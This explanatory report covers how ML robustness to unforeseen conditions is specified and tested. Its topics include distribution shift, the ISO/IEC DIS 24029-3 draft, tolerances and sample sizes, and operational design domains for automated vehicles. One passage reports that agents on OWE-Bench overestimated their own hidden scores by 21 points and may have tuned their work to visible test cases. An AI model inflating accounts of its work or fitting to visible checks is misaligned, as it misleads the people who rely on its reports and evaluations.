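# Assessing how robust machine-learning models are to situations they were not designed for

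## What does robustness to an unforeseen situation mean?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or working conditions change. Developers build a machine-learning model by fitting a program to examples, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, instead of writing out its rules. They test the model on further examples and put it into use if it scores well enough. Eventually its input includes something that the examples did not contain, such as smoke in a camera image or an unfamiliar dialect in a speech recording. An unforeseen situation is a condition that was absent both from the model's training and from the list of conditions its assessors wrote down.

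Assessors cannot design a test for a situation they have not thought of, so they can only gather evidence from foreseen conditions and then argue about how far it applies to unforeseen ones.

### What an ordinary test score covers

Developers usually collect a pool of examples, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest, and test it on the examples they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution. The average error on the test set therefore reliably estimates the error on new examples from that distribution, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows.

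The test data come from a distribution P, and the inputs a model receives in use come from a distribution Q. The test score estimates the model's average error under P, so kinds of input that are rare under P barely affect it, and absent kinds don't affect it at all. If 5 of 1,000 test photographs show night scenes, a model that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point. It could score 99% on the test and still fail on nearly every photograph in use if Q consists of night scenes. Ten times as much test data from P would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy on mostly daytime scenes.

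For this reason Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, treat good performance on data from the training distribution as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Applying a score from P to Q requires a further premise about how the two are related, and that premise needs its own evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this premise a linking assumption and gives some idea of how weak it can be. The study compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another but only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Assessors therefore cannot infer anything about ordinary traffic from a clean result on those benchmarks (a test in which they observed no failure) unless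 the linking assumption is supported. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers type, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

### Three ways for the data to change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it meets in use. The standard classification starts from the joint probability of an input X and its correct answer Y, which factors in two ways:

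P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the following three types of shift, each of which changes one factor while holding the factor paired with it fixed.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, P(X), while the relation between input and answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. An example from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, is a vision model that learned from daytime images and now runs at night.
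- Label shift: the class frequencies change, P(Y), while the inputs typical of each class, P(X | Y), stay the same. A screening model moves from a specialist clinic, where half the patients are ill, to the general population, where one person in a hundred is. (*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift.)
- Concept drift: the relation between input and answer changes, P(Y | X), while the inputs stay the same. A recession arrives, and loan applicants with the same files as last year's default more often.

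These shifts cause errors in different ways. Under covariate shift, the correct answers stay the same, but the model may have learned them badly in regions where it had few examples. Label shift can make a model's predictions much less reliable even if it recognises each class as well as before. Suppose the screening model flags 90% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy people, both in the clinic and in the general population. In the clinic, where half the patients are ill, 90% of its positive results are correct. Among 10,000 people from the general population, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so about 8% of its positive results are correct.

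Label shift can at least be repaired if someone knows the new frequencies. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports an experiment with CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, including some that the assistant doesn't support. The system answered only when it was confident enough. When unsupported requests rose to 30% of traffic, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the true new frequencies brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

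Comparing old inputs with new ones cannot reveal concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before and only the correct answers have changed. Detecting it requires correct answers for recent inputs.

Most real shifts combine more than one kind of change. Hodge and colleagues list importing a car designed for American roads to Britain among the causes of covariate shift. The weather and the other vehicles do look different, but the relation between input and answer also changes, because the same view of an empty road now calls for a different lane.

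### What a checkable claim contains

A draft standard on testing neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), defines a robust AI system as one that can keep performing as well as it normally does "under any circumstances". ISO still lists the standard as a draft, with voting closed. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds the same definition in an earlier part of the series, which European standards bodies have already adopted.

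No finite test can confirm robustness in that sense, because some circumstance always remains untried, but a single failure can refute it. Taken literally, the definition also excludes every useful system. For example, no image classifier can maintain its performance when the lens is covered.

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proved that even a much more modest demand can be too strong. An example is requiring a classifier of handwritten digits to be robust whenever it answers "2", meaning that it must give the same answer for every realistic image within some fixed distance of the one at hand. Suppose that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the one before. If the classifier reads the first image as a 2, it must also read the second as a 2. That answer must be robust too, so the classifier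 must read the third image as a 2, and so on, until it reads a perfectly clear 7 as a 2. Under these conditions, a behaviour can be robust everywhere only if the classifier shows it on all realistic inputs or on none.

One can dispute the morphing premise, but Hornischer's main theorem does without it, relying instead on other assumptions about what makes behaviour trustworthy. It is easier to drop the requirement that the answer stay the same around every input. Hornischer considers a probabilistic notion of robustness a promising start, and a stated tolerance is similar in that it lets a small share of answers change.

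Ben Braiek and Khomh arrive at a definition that assessors can use. A model is robust if variations of its input, within a stated domain of changes, do not push its performance below a permitted level. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, likewise ask whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes. Spelled out, a checkable claim has three parts:

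1. a domain of use, the set of inputs and conditions that the makers intend the system to handle, which they describe by attributes such as lighting, language or sensor type;
2. a range of changes, each of them a perturbation (a specified change to an input or its conditions, such as noise, fog or a typing error) or a shift to some other stated population;
3. a tolerance, the largest drop in performance, or the highest failure rate, that the assessors accept.

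In symbols, with A for the performance measure, D for the domain of use, Δ for the range of changes and τ for the tolerance, the version with a performance drop reads:

A(D) − A(δ(D)) ≤ τ for every change δ in Δ

The assessors have to fix τ before the test, or they can always find a value that the result satisfies. They should also state A(D), because a recogniser that outputs the same word for every input shows no drop.

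Even this claim covers more cases than anyone can test, but unlike a claim about "any circumstances", it defines a population to sample from. Assessors can draw samples from the stated domain and range and use the results to work out how high the failure rate could be.

Leaving out one of the parts makes results look comparable when they are not. Tamponi and colleagues contrast two medical image classifiers. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, with six methods of deliberately altering an image to mislead the model. The other, which detects signs of tuberculosis, was trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Both studies measured robustness, but neither result is evidence of robustness to the other kind of change. Tolerances also differ, and Ben Braiek and Khomh expect a much smaller one for a clinical aid than for a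 spam filter.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, insist that the domain of use is "part of the claim itself", though it is the part people most readily treat as a minor detail. A crash rate from certain cities, roads and weather describes driving in those conditions, and extending it to others takes new evidence. The domain is much harder to state for a chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations gives no reason to think that future users' conversations will follow it.

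### Inside and outside the domain of use

The ISO draft distinguishes in-domain from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness using the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that domain, such as background conversation, hiss from a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file, or an English technical term that has become part of German. OOD robustness concerns inputs or conditions that lie outside the domain or follow a different distribution, such as Austrian German, which differs in vocabulary and pronunciation. Buyers can learn from tests on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the recogniser in Austria, but such tests don't make it a product for Austria.

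The draft also counts a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern. Suppose a speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers, and it gets 5% of men's words and 15% of women's words wrong (invented figures). Its overall error rate is then 10%. If 80% of the speakers in actual use are male, the rate falls to 7%, and if 80% are female, it rises to 13%. A detector that inspects one recording at a time would miss either shift, because no single recording is unusual.

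Being outside the domain of use also differs from being unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside, even though the model may never have learned it. The model may handle both equally badly, but assessors should treat them differently. Makers can deal with Chinese signs by restricting where the vehicle drives, whereas a failure on the rare European sign counts against the claim they made.

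### Three grades of unforeseen

The types of shift describe what changed in the data, but how unforeseen a situation is depends on what the assessors had considered. The table applies three grades of this to the German recogniser and gives the evidence relevant to each.

| Grade | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A listed condition at an untested strength or in an untested combination | Café noise louder than any in the test, or café noise together with a cheap microphone | Written criteria with tests at rising strengths and in combination; measured resistance to defined attacks; statistical limits on the failure rate |
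| An unlisted condition of a familiar type | Dropouts on a bad phone line, where the list had only noise and echo | Tests with perturbations that the developers never saw; comparisons of scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions |
| A condition of a type nobody considered | Calls in synthetic voices, when every assessor had pictured human speakers | Checks on whether the model detects that a case is strange; trials of agents on tasks new to them; reports from use; estimates of how many kinds of failure remain unseen |

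Even a careful list of conditions leaves some combinations untested, because there are too many to test. Ten conditions at five strengths each make 50 single tests and 1,125 tests of pairs. If every condition may be absent or present at any of its strengths, there are 6¹⁰ settings, about 60 million. The ISO draft calls for tests of each perturbation separately and of "meaningful combinations", so someone has to judge which combinations are meaningful. Still, the assessors know which settings they skipped and can test a sample of them.

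An argument that a model is robust to an unlisted condition of a familiar type relies on analogy with the tested conditions. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe chosen distortions as a proxy for shifts that nobody anticipated. The proxy is only as good as the resemblance between the tested distortions and those that occur later, and the test does not measure that resemblance.

Assessors cannot appeal to resemblance when nobody has considered a type of situation. They can recognize examples of such types, including the synthetic voices in the table, only in hindsight. In advance, they can study how the system reacts to unfamiliar situations in general and what happens around it when it fails. Afterwards, they can extend the list of types. The ISO draft recommends collecting field data on failures to find "previously unknown perturbation categories".

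A situation's grade depends on how the assessor worded the list. Phone-line dropouts are in some sense covered by a list that includes "any degradation of the audio signal", but not by one that includes only "café noise, 60 decibels". Vague entries make a list look complete without adding any tests, so it is fairer to grade a situation against the conditions that assessors described specifically enough to test.

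### Failing and misjudging

A model's performance can drop because it gets strange cases wrong or because it declines to handle them. A misjudgement is a wrong output or action that the model gives as if the case were ordinary, without abstaining, asking or handing over. Suppose two speech recognisers each receive 1,000 Austrian utterances. One transcribes 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, with no sign of doubt. The other transcribes 600 correctly, passes 395 to a human typist and gets 5 wrong. The first transcribes more utterances correctly but makes twenty times as many misjudgements, so many hospitals would sensibly buy the second for medical dictation.

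Current AI agents both fail and misjudge whether their work is ready, and the two problems can be measured separately. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft that a private simulator then flew under 34 hidden conditions. The agents could test their work on some provided cases but not on the hidden ones that decided the score. They failed more on the hidden cases, where their scores were on average 18 points lower than on the provided ones. Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap, because some hidden cases follow the same distribution as the provided ones, and agents may have tuned their work to the cases they could see. The models also misjudged whether their work was ready, overestimating their own hidden scores by 21 points on average.

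A weak system may still be safe if it stops and hands over control. The ISO draft allows for this kind of robustness, which the organisation around the model achieves by having an operator take over. The test is then whether the system detects the condition that should trigger the handover. Hodge and colleagues likewise describe detection as a trigger for human intervention or a safe fallback.

Abstaining has drawbacks too, so a claim about a system that can abstain needs one tolerance for misjudgements and another for declined cases. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, when the relation between requests and correct outcomes shifted by 5%, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 by roughly halving the share of requests the system answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered none. Whether abstaining is safe depends on what happens to the declined cases.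 A typist can transcribe a declined recording an hour later, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

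## How are assessment criteria written for a task whose conditions will change?

A checkable claim about robustness specifies a domain of use, a range of changes and a tolerance. The 16-page draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 explains how to specify all three for neural networks. ISO closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026. Two standards that the draft relies on for measuring performance are also unfinished, according to ISO's list of its AI projects. They are a revision of ISO/IEC 4213, which would extend it from classification to tasks such as regression, and ISO/IEC 23282, on language processing.

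In a hypothetical example, a railway mounts a fixed camera above a level crossing, and a neural network labels each image "clear" or "blocked". The network will run for years in weather the railway cannot control.

### Describing the domain and listing the changes

The assessors first describe the domain of use as a set of attributes with limits. For the crossing, the attributes might be visibility in metres, brightness, rain or snow, and the kinds of road user that pass. Car makers write a similar description, called the operational design domain. According to the ISO draft, choosing the attributes is often not straightforward.

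The assessors then list perturbations, for which the draft gives two methods. The top-down method starts from the domain and breaks each attribute into parts, so that weather becomes rain, snow and fog. Each entry needs a type, a range of strengths and a justification. For example, the assessors would write "fog with visibility between 100 and 500 metres, by day or night" rather than just "fog". The bottom-up method starts from failures in real data. After the first winter, the railway's logs might show errors when a spider's web hangs across the lens or headlights glare off wet rails.

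The draft recommends the top-down route at the start, when there is no system yet and so no record of its failures. Once developers have data, they can use the failures they observe to correct the list. The top-down route can miss hazards such as spiders' webs, which nobody would derive from a list of weather conditions, and a failure log contains only failures that have already happened and been noticed. Whenever development reveals a new risk, the draft also requires developers to set a tolerance for it.

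### Stating the expected behaviour

Next, the assessors decide what the network should do when a listed change occurs. The draft describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Stability: the output stays the same. If fog drifts over an empty crossing, the answer remains "clear".
- Sensitivity: the output or the model's confidence may move, but only within a set limit. Confidence in "clear" may fall by 10 points in light rain, for instance, but not by 40.
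- Relevance: the output depends on the parts of the input that ought to matter. An analyst checks which pixels influenced the answer and whether they show the road or the time stamp in the corner.
- Reachability: a system that acts repeatedly does or does not arrive at a given state. Here the state to avoid is a green signal for the train while a car stands on the track.

Stability and sensitivity are the easiest to test, because each image counts as a separate case. Testing relevance relies on people judging one image at a time, and the draft warns that their judgements are subjective and hard to generalise. Testing reachability requires whole sequences of images and actions. Since a sample can miss the few sequences that end badly, the draft restricts statistical tests of reachability to systems with a small enough range of outputs.

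Stability is only a sensible demand for changes that leave the correct answer alone, as fog does and a stalled lorry does not.

### Choosing the measure

Tamponi and colleagues divide a robustness criterion into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first part is the performance measure, and a poor choice can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 test images show a blocked crossing. In normal conditions the network misses 10 of these and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94%. In fog it misses 30 and again raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 92%. Accuracy drops by only 2 points, but recall, the share of blocked crossings that the network catches, drops from 90% to 70%.

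The ISO draft offers two main ways to measure the chosen behaviour. One is the drop in performance between normal and changed conditions, which the draft describes as especially useful for OOD robustness. The other is the failure rate on targeted tests, for changes the assessors understand well enough to produce on demand. The draft takes examples from CheckList, a testing method for language systems. In one, a tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a post, and counts how often the output changes. In another, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the system's confidence in a positive reading doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

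*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for networks that output a number, such as a demand forecast. The measure suggests an upper bound on the mean squared error under a given amount of input noise. The bound holds with high probability and can be computed without access to the network's internals. A criterion could then set a tolerance for this bound instead of for the average error in one test.

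Some of the draft's other measures are weaker grounds for a pass. The draft says assessors should use two of them only to compare models: one based on how well the data separate into classes, and one based on the curvature of the network's output space. It also treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a network that is 99% sure of "clear" in every foggy image would score very well, even on the images that show a car.

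### Three types of dataset

The draft distinguishes three types of dataset, which differ in how they represent the change under test.

| Type | At the level crossing | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common dataset | Ordinary images, to which a program adds fog during the test | The program's fog may not look like real fog |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs of images that differ only in fog | Real pairs are hard to find |
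| Set-level contrastive data | One set of clear images and a separate set of foggy ones | The sets may differ in more than fog |

A common dataset can be used even if it has no correct answers. In metamorphic testing, the tester compares the model's output before and after a change to the input, and only needs to know whether the output should have stayed the same. This saves labelling, but it doesn't measure a drop in accuracy, because an answer that changes from wrong to right also counts as a failure of stability.

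For set-level data, the draft requires the change being tested to be the main difference between the sets. If most of the foggy images from the crossing were taken on autumn mornings and most of the clear ones on summer afternoons, low light may account for part of the drop in performance. Matching the two sets by hour and season would help. Pairs of images from the fixed camera would also help, because they show the same road before and after the fog comes in, although the traffic will have moved.

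The draft also lists cross-validation as a way to prepare data. Developers divide a pool of examples into parts, train on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set. According to the draft, steady scores suggest a robust model. Steady scores suggest that the result does not depend on one lucky split, but if the pool has no foggy images, they are no evidence of how the model performs in fog, and the same is true of any score from a random split.

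### Fixing the tolerance

The draft requires assessors to set the tolerance before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. Tolerances have to differ between uses, but because the draft gives no numbers, a maker can choose a tolerance of 15 points and still follow the procedure, as long as it documents a justification.

One way to justify a threshold is to work backwards from harm. Suppose the crossing is blocked in fog 50 times a year while a train is due, and the railway's second safeguard can handle 6 misses a year. The model must then detect at least 44 of the 50 blockages, so its recall in fog can drop from the normal 90% to no lower than 88%.

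*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for turning the European Union's AI Act into automated checks, gives a formula for cases where the law asks only for an "appropriate" level of robustness:

required pass rate = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerable degradation)

The baseline is the level that the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. If the railway's supplier claims 94% and declares a tolerable degradation of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the network must reach 91%. A supplier that claims only 80% must still reach 90%, so claiming less can't lower the target below the floor. Many narrow tasks have no benchmark, though, so somebody has to choose the floor as well.

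The timing rule has a loophole too. If the makers set no tolerance at the outset, the draft lets them set one during development, after they have measured baseline performance. This does little harm if they have tested only in normal conditions, but if they have already seen results in fog, they can pick a tolerance that their network meets.

### How many cases the test needs

Under the draft's rule, a system passes if the measured drop is smaller than the tolerance. Suppose the railway sets a tolerance of 3 percentage points of accuracy and tests the network on 1,000 clear images and 1,000 separate foggy ones, all independent. Accuracy is 94% in clear conditions and 92% in fog, so the drop is 2 points and the network passes.

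Another 2,000 images would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error of the difference, which measures this variation, is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0114

or 1.14 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured drop, from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. The data are compatible with fog making no difference, and also with a drop well above the tolerance.

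Comparing only the measured drop with the tolerance also makes a bad system more likely to pass a small test than a large one. If the network's true drop is 4 points, it should fail, but it passes about one time in five with 1,000 images in each set and about one time in three with 100.

A stricter rule would require the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to lie below the tolerance. The upper end is 1.645 standard errors above the measured drop, so if the drop stays at 2 points, those 1.645 standard errors must fit into the remaining 1 point:

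n ≥ 1.645² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.01² ≈ 3,500 images per set

Even this is optimistic, because if the true drop is 2 points, the measured drop will be above 2 about half the time and the network will fail the assessment. To give the network an 80% chance of passing, the railway needs about 8,000 images per set.

Pairs reduce the number. Suppose each foggy image has a clear twin, and that among 1,000 pairs the network gets 50 wrong in both versions, 10 wrong only in the clear version and 30 wrong only in fog. Accuracy is again 94% and 92%. The 50 scenes that are hard in any weather now cancel out, as do the 910 that the network gets right both times, and only the 40 pairs with different results add to the uncertainty. With b for the share of pairs wrong only in fog and c for the share wrong only in the clear version, the variance of the measured drop is

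(b + c − (b − c)²) / n = (0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²) / n = 0.0396 / n

compared with 0.13 / n for separate sets of n images each. About 1,070 pairs are enough to show a drop below 3 points if it stays at 2. The saving depends on how far the errors overlap. If errors in fog had nothing to do with errors in clear weather, pairing would save nothing.

Whether the network passes on the same 1,000 pairs also depends on the measure. Since there are only two possible answers, the network changed its answer in all 40 pairs where it got just one version wrong. Its failure rate on a stability test is therefore 4%, which exceeds a 3% tolerance, even though its accuracy fell by only 2 points.

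A model that passes the test for each perturbation may still fail when perturbations are combined, and the ISO draft requires assessors to test combinations too. Fog and darkness might each lower a model's score by 2 points, while fog at night lowers it by 10 because headlights light up the mist. Assessors also should not pool the results, because rare conditions barely affect an average. The draft therefore sets a tolerance for each part of the domain and asks assessors to justify how they divide the data.

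Each extra condition increases the number of images needed. Suppose the railway tests ten conditions under the stricter rule, and a good network has an 80% chance of passing each one. If the outcomes are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 17,400 images per set for each condition, again assuming a 2-point drop. Few assessors will have that many foggy images, so they are likely to use a program that can add artificial fog to as many images as they need.

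### Lowering the strength until the model passes

Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure for testing models with artificial perturbations. It comes from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. The procedure starts from a requirement, written in a fixed form, that sets the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. The engineer records the type of task, data and perturbation, chooses a suitable tool, perturbs the test set, and compares the model's performance on the perturbed and original data to determine the next step.

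1. If it is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement.
2. If it is slightly above, the engineer lowers the strength until the difference becomes tolerable, or keeps testing at ever lower strengths to map the model's whole range.
3. If it is far above, the engineer stops and reports the result.

Awadid and Robert do not define "slightly" or "far". The programme's tools simulate image defects that have specific physical causes, including blur from a vibrating camera, noise from heat in the sensor, and dead pixels, lines or columns.

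Suppose the railway asks for a drop of at most 3 points at a visibility of 100 metres. The network loses 3.8 points at 100 metres, 3.3 at 150 and 2.1 at 200. It fails the requirement, but the engineer can also report that it tolerates fog down to a visibility of about 200 metres, which is more useful than reporting only the failure. The railway can then retrain the network, or it can narrow the domain of use and rely on another safeguard whenever visibility falls below 200 metres.

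Each new fog strength tested also gives the network another chance to pass by luck, so the engineer should confirm the final figure on fresh images. Stopping at the first pass is also risky because performance may not improve steadily as the fog thins. A network that learned from clear images and dense fog might do worst in light mist, which the engineer would discover only by testing the whole range.

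The programme's partners have tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual checks in industry. Awadid and Robert call the experience highly valuable, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether models that passed went on to work well in the factory.

### When a poor model has little to lose

A test that measures only how much performance drops when conditions change can favour a bad model over a good one. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) therefore scored quality and stability separately in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a study of trajectory prediction, in which a model for a self-driving car forecasts where road users will go. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and held back unusual ones for testing instead of splitting the data at random.

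The researchers deliberately split the scenes in three ways. The first test set held the 15% of scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the car's own decisions, and the researchers masked out those road users to see whether the forecasts changed. The second held the 15% with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as scenes where several vehicles cross the car's path. The third held scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long straight corridors. With a random split, errors on the test scenes were on average within about 1% of those on familiar scenes. With the three deliberate splits, the average error in the predicted end point rose by 21%, 11% and 13%, respectively.

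Both scores use the ratio of a reference error to the model's own error, so a higher ratio is better:

score = average over the error measures of √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-out scenes)

For quality, the reference is a naive model that uses only the car's past movement, not the map or other traffic. For stability, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split. The table gives each model's scores, averaged over the three shifts, and some of its results on the safety-relevant scenes. The end-point error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of six predictions. A collision means a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

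| Model | Quality | Stability | End-point error, familiar → held-out | Collisions, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 11.0 → 11.3 m | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.8 → 3.3 m | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 3.8 → 4.1 m | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.1 → 2.4 m | 6.6% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.2 → 3.5 m | 7.0% |

Ranking the models by stability nearly reverses their ranking by accuracy. The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. Its end-point error grew by only 3% on the safety-relevant scenes, while Wayformer's grew by 11%. A criterion that allowed error to grow by at most 5% would pass the naive model, which misses by 11 metres, and fail Wayformer, which misses by 2.4 metres.

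Two scores are better than one, but averaging within each score hides differences in collision rates. Wayformer has the best quality score, although its predicted paths collide more often than the naive model's. AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45% from familiar to held-out scenes, the largest relative increase of the five models, but was still the lowest. Anyone choosing a model for a car would want a separate limit on collisions.

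The stability score also reflects how hard the scenes are. The naive model scores 1.19 on unusual road layouts, apparently better than with no shift, probably because straight roads are easy to predict from past movement alone. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences such as 0.97 against 0.99 may be due to chance. They acknowledge that the choice of reference model is an open problem. Their scores compare models but do not set a pass mark, so assessors who need one still have to combine a limit on the drop with a minimum level of performance, as the floor in *Governance-as-Code* does.

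### Testing again in operation

A test result can go out of date before the system is first used. Engineers may store the network's numbers with less precision so that it can run on a small processor beside the track, and the ISO draft recommends checking that the system still meets its tolerances after such a change. Once the system is running, its operator must regularly collect data that represent current use and test against the same tolerances. Under the draft, the risk assessment determines how often to test, with more frequent tests for riskier uses.

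Some events call for a new assessment even when none is scheduled. If the network keeps learning in use, the draft requires testing the updated version on both the new data and the old, since a network that is learning to handle snow may get worse at handling fog. A midlife review repeats the original tests and records how the network and its domain have changed. If the logs show a new type of failure, a corresponding entry is added to the list of perturbations, with its own tolerance. In security, NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has published a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

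The draft gives no size for the repeat tests. If the railway labels 200 images a month, the margin of error on an accuracy of 94% is about 3.3 points either way, which is wider than its whole tolerance. If 2% of images are foggy, only about four of the 200 will show fog. The railway can test more foggy images by selecting them for labelling and pooling several months of them, though pooling would make a sudden fault take longer to show up. It can also track visibility and brightness in every image without labels, and order a full re-test when they move outside the range that the original assessment covered.

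## How do safety rules for cars, aircraft and high-risk AI treat situations no one listed?

Regulators of cars and aircraft cannot list every situation a system might meet, so they restrict where it may operate and require its maker to keep looking for unlisted hazards. They also require driverless cars to have a way to stop when they can't continue.

### The operational design domain

The car industry's version of a domain of use is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive itself. A manufacturer might specify certain city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, and rain but not snow.

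The vehicle is supposed to cope without help inside its ODD. A UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, describes automated driving systems as able to manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within their ODD. That wording leaves out situations nobody could reasonably expect, even when they occur on a permitted street in permitted weather.

When the vehicle leaves its ODD, what it must do depends on whether it has a fallback user, a person who has to be ready to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a security company's summary of new UN rules, the system first checks that the fallback user is ready, then hands over control. If that person doesn't respond, or if there is no fallback user, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

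The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules. A proposed passage for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle in this condition as fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might have stopped in its lane or on the shoulder, left the motorway, or driven to the nearest parking spot. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where.

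A vehicle can react only to limits that it can detect. Engineers can build a check for snow if the vehicle's operational design domain excludes it, but if nobody thought of volcanic ash, the car may drive through it as normal.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. As a hypothetical example, a camera with no fault could mistake the white side of a lorry for sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them.

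| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian on a lit crossing | Low sun hides a red light from the camera |
| Unknown | The car meets a carnival float and happens to treat it as a slow lorry | The car meets a polished tanker and sees an empty road reflected in it |

Developers try to move scenarios out of the unsafe column. If a test driver meets the tanker, that scenario becomes known but is still unsafe. Developers can then retrain the detector, add a radar check, or keep the car off roads that such tankers use. Once tests show the remedy works, they count the scenario as known and safe.

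ISO 21448 doesn't require developers to eliminate every unknown hazard. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Searching for what is missing

Developers compile a catalogue of scenarios from the ODD, crash records and engineers' judgement. An entry usually describes a general scenario, such as another car cutting in, with adjustable parameters such as speed, distance and road surface. A concrete scenario has a fixed value for each parameter. As with combinations of perturbations, there are too many concrete scenarios to test them all.

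*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) concludes that people cannot write a comprehensive set of edge cases by hand, and that an operational design domain (ODD) specification may not capture every possible scenario. It proposes using AI agents to generate edge cases. The agents may well suggest hazards that a team of engineers missed, but nobody can count the hazards that both missed.

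Simulation is good at finding dangerous combinations of conditions that someone has already modelled. A simulator without reflective surfaces will not reveal the hazard posed by a polished tanker. Driving on real roads can reveal it, because traffic includes things nobody programmed, but if the hazard is rare, a test fleet will seldom encounter it.

No one can tell from the catalogue how large the unknown-unsafe area is. Suppose one developer has recorded 200 hazards and another 2,000. The second may have a worse car, may have searched harder, or may have split "pedestrian with an umbrella" into fifty entries. The number of entries is also a poor measure of risk, because one missing scenario that occurs daily matters more than a hundred that each occur once a decade.

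A falling rate of discovery is better evidence, but it can also mislead. If a first batch of 10,000 simulations exposes 40 new hazards and a second batch exposes only four, the developers may have found most of the hazards, or the simulator may keep generating the same kinds of street. To estimate how many hazards remain, the developers need an assumption about how their simulations sample real-world situations.

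### What the UN rules on automated driving ask for

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved two legal instruments with the same technical requirements for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems.

One is a global technical regulation, which twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, established by consensus vote on 24 June, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). It does not bind carmakers directly. Each country is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or to give notice of why it cannot, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

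The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries would recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

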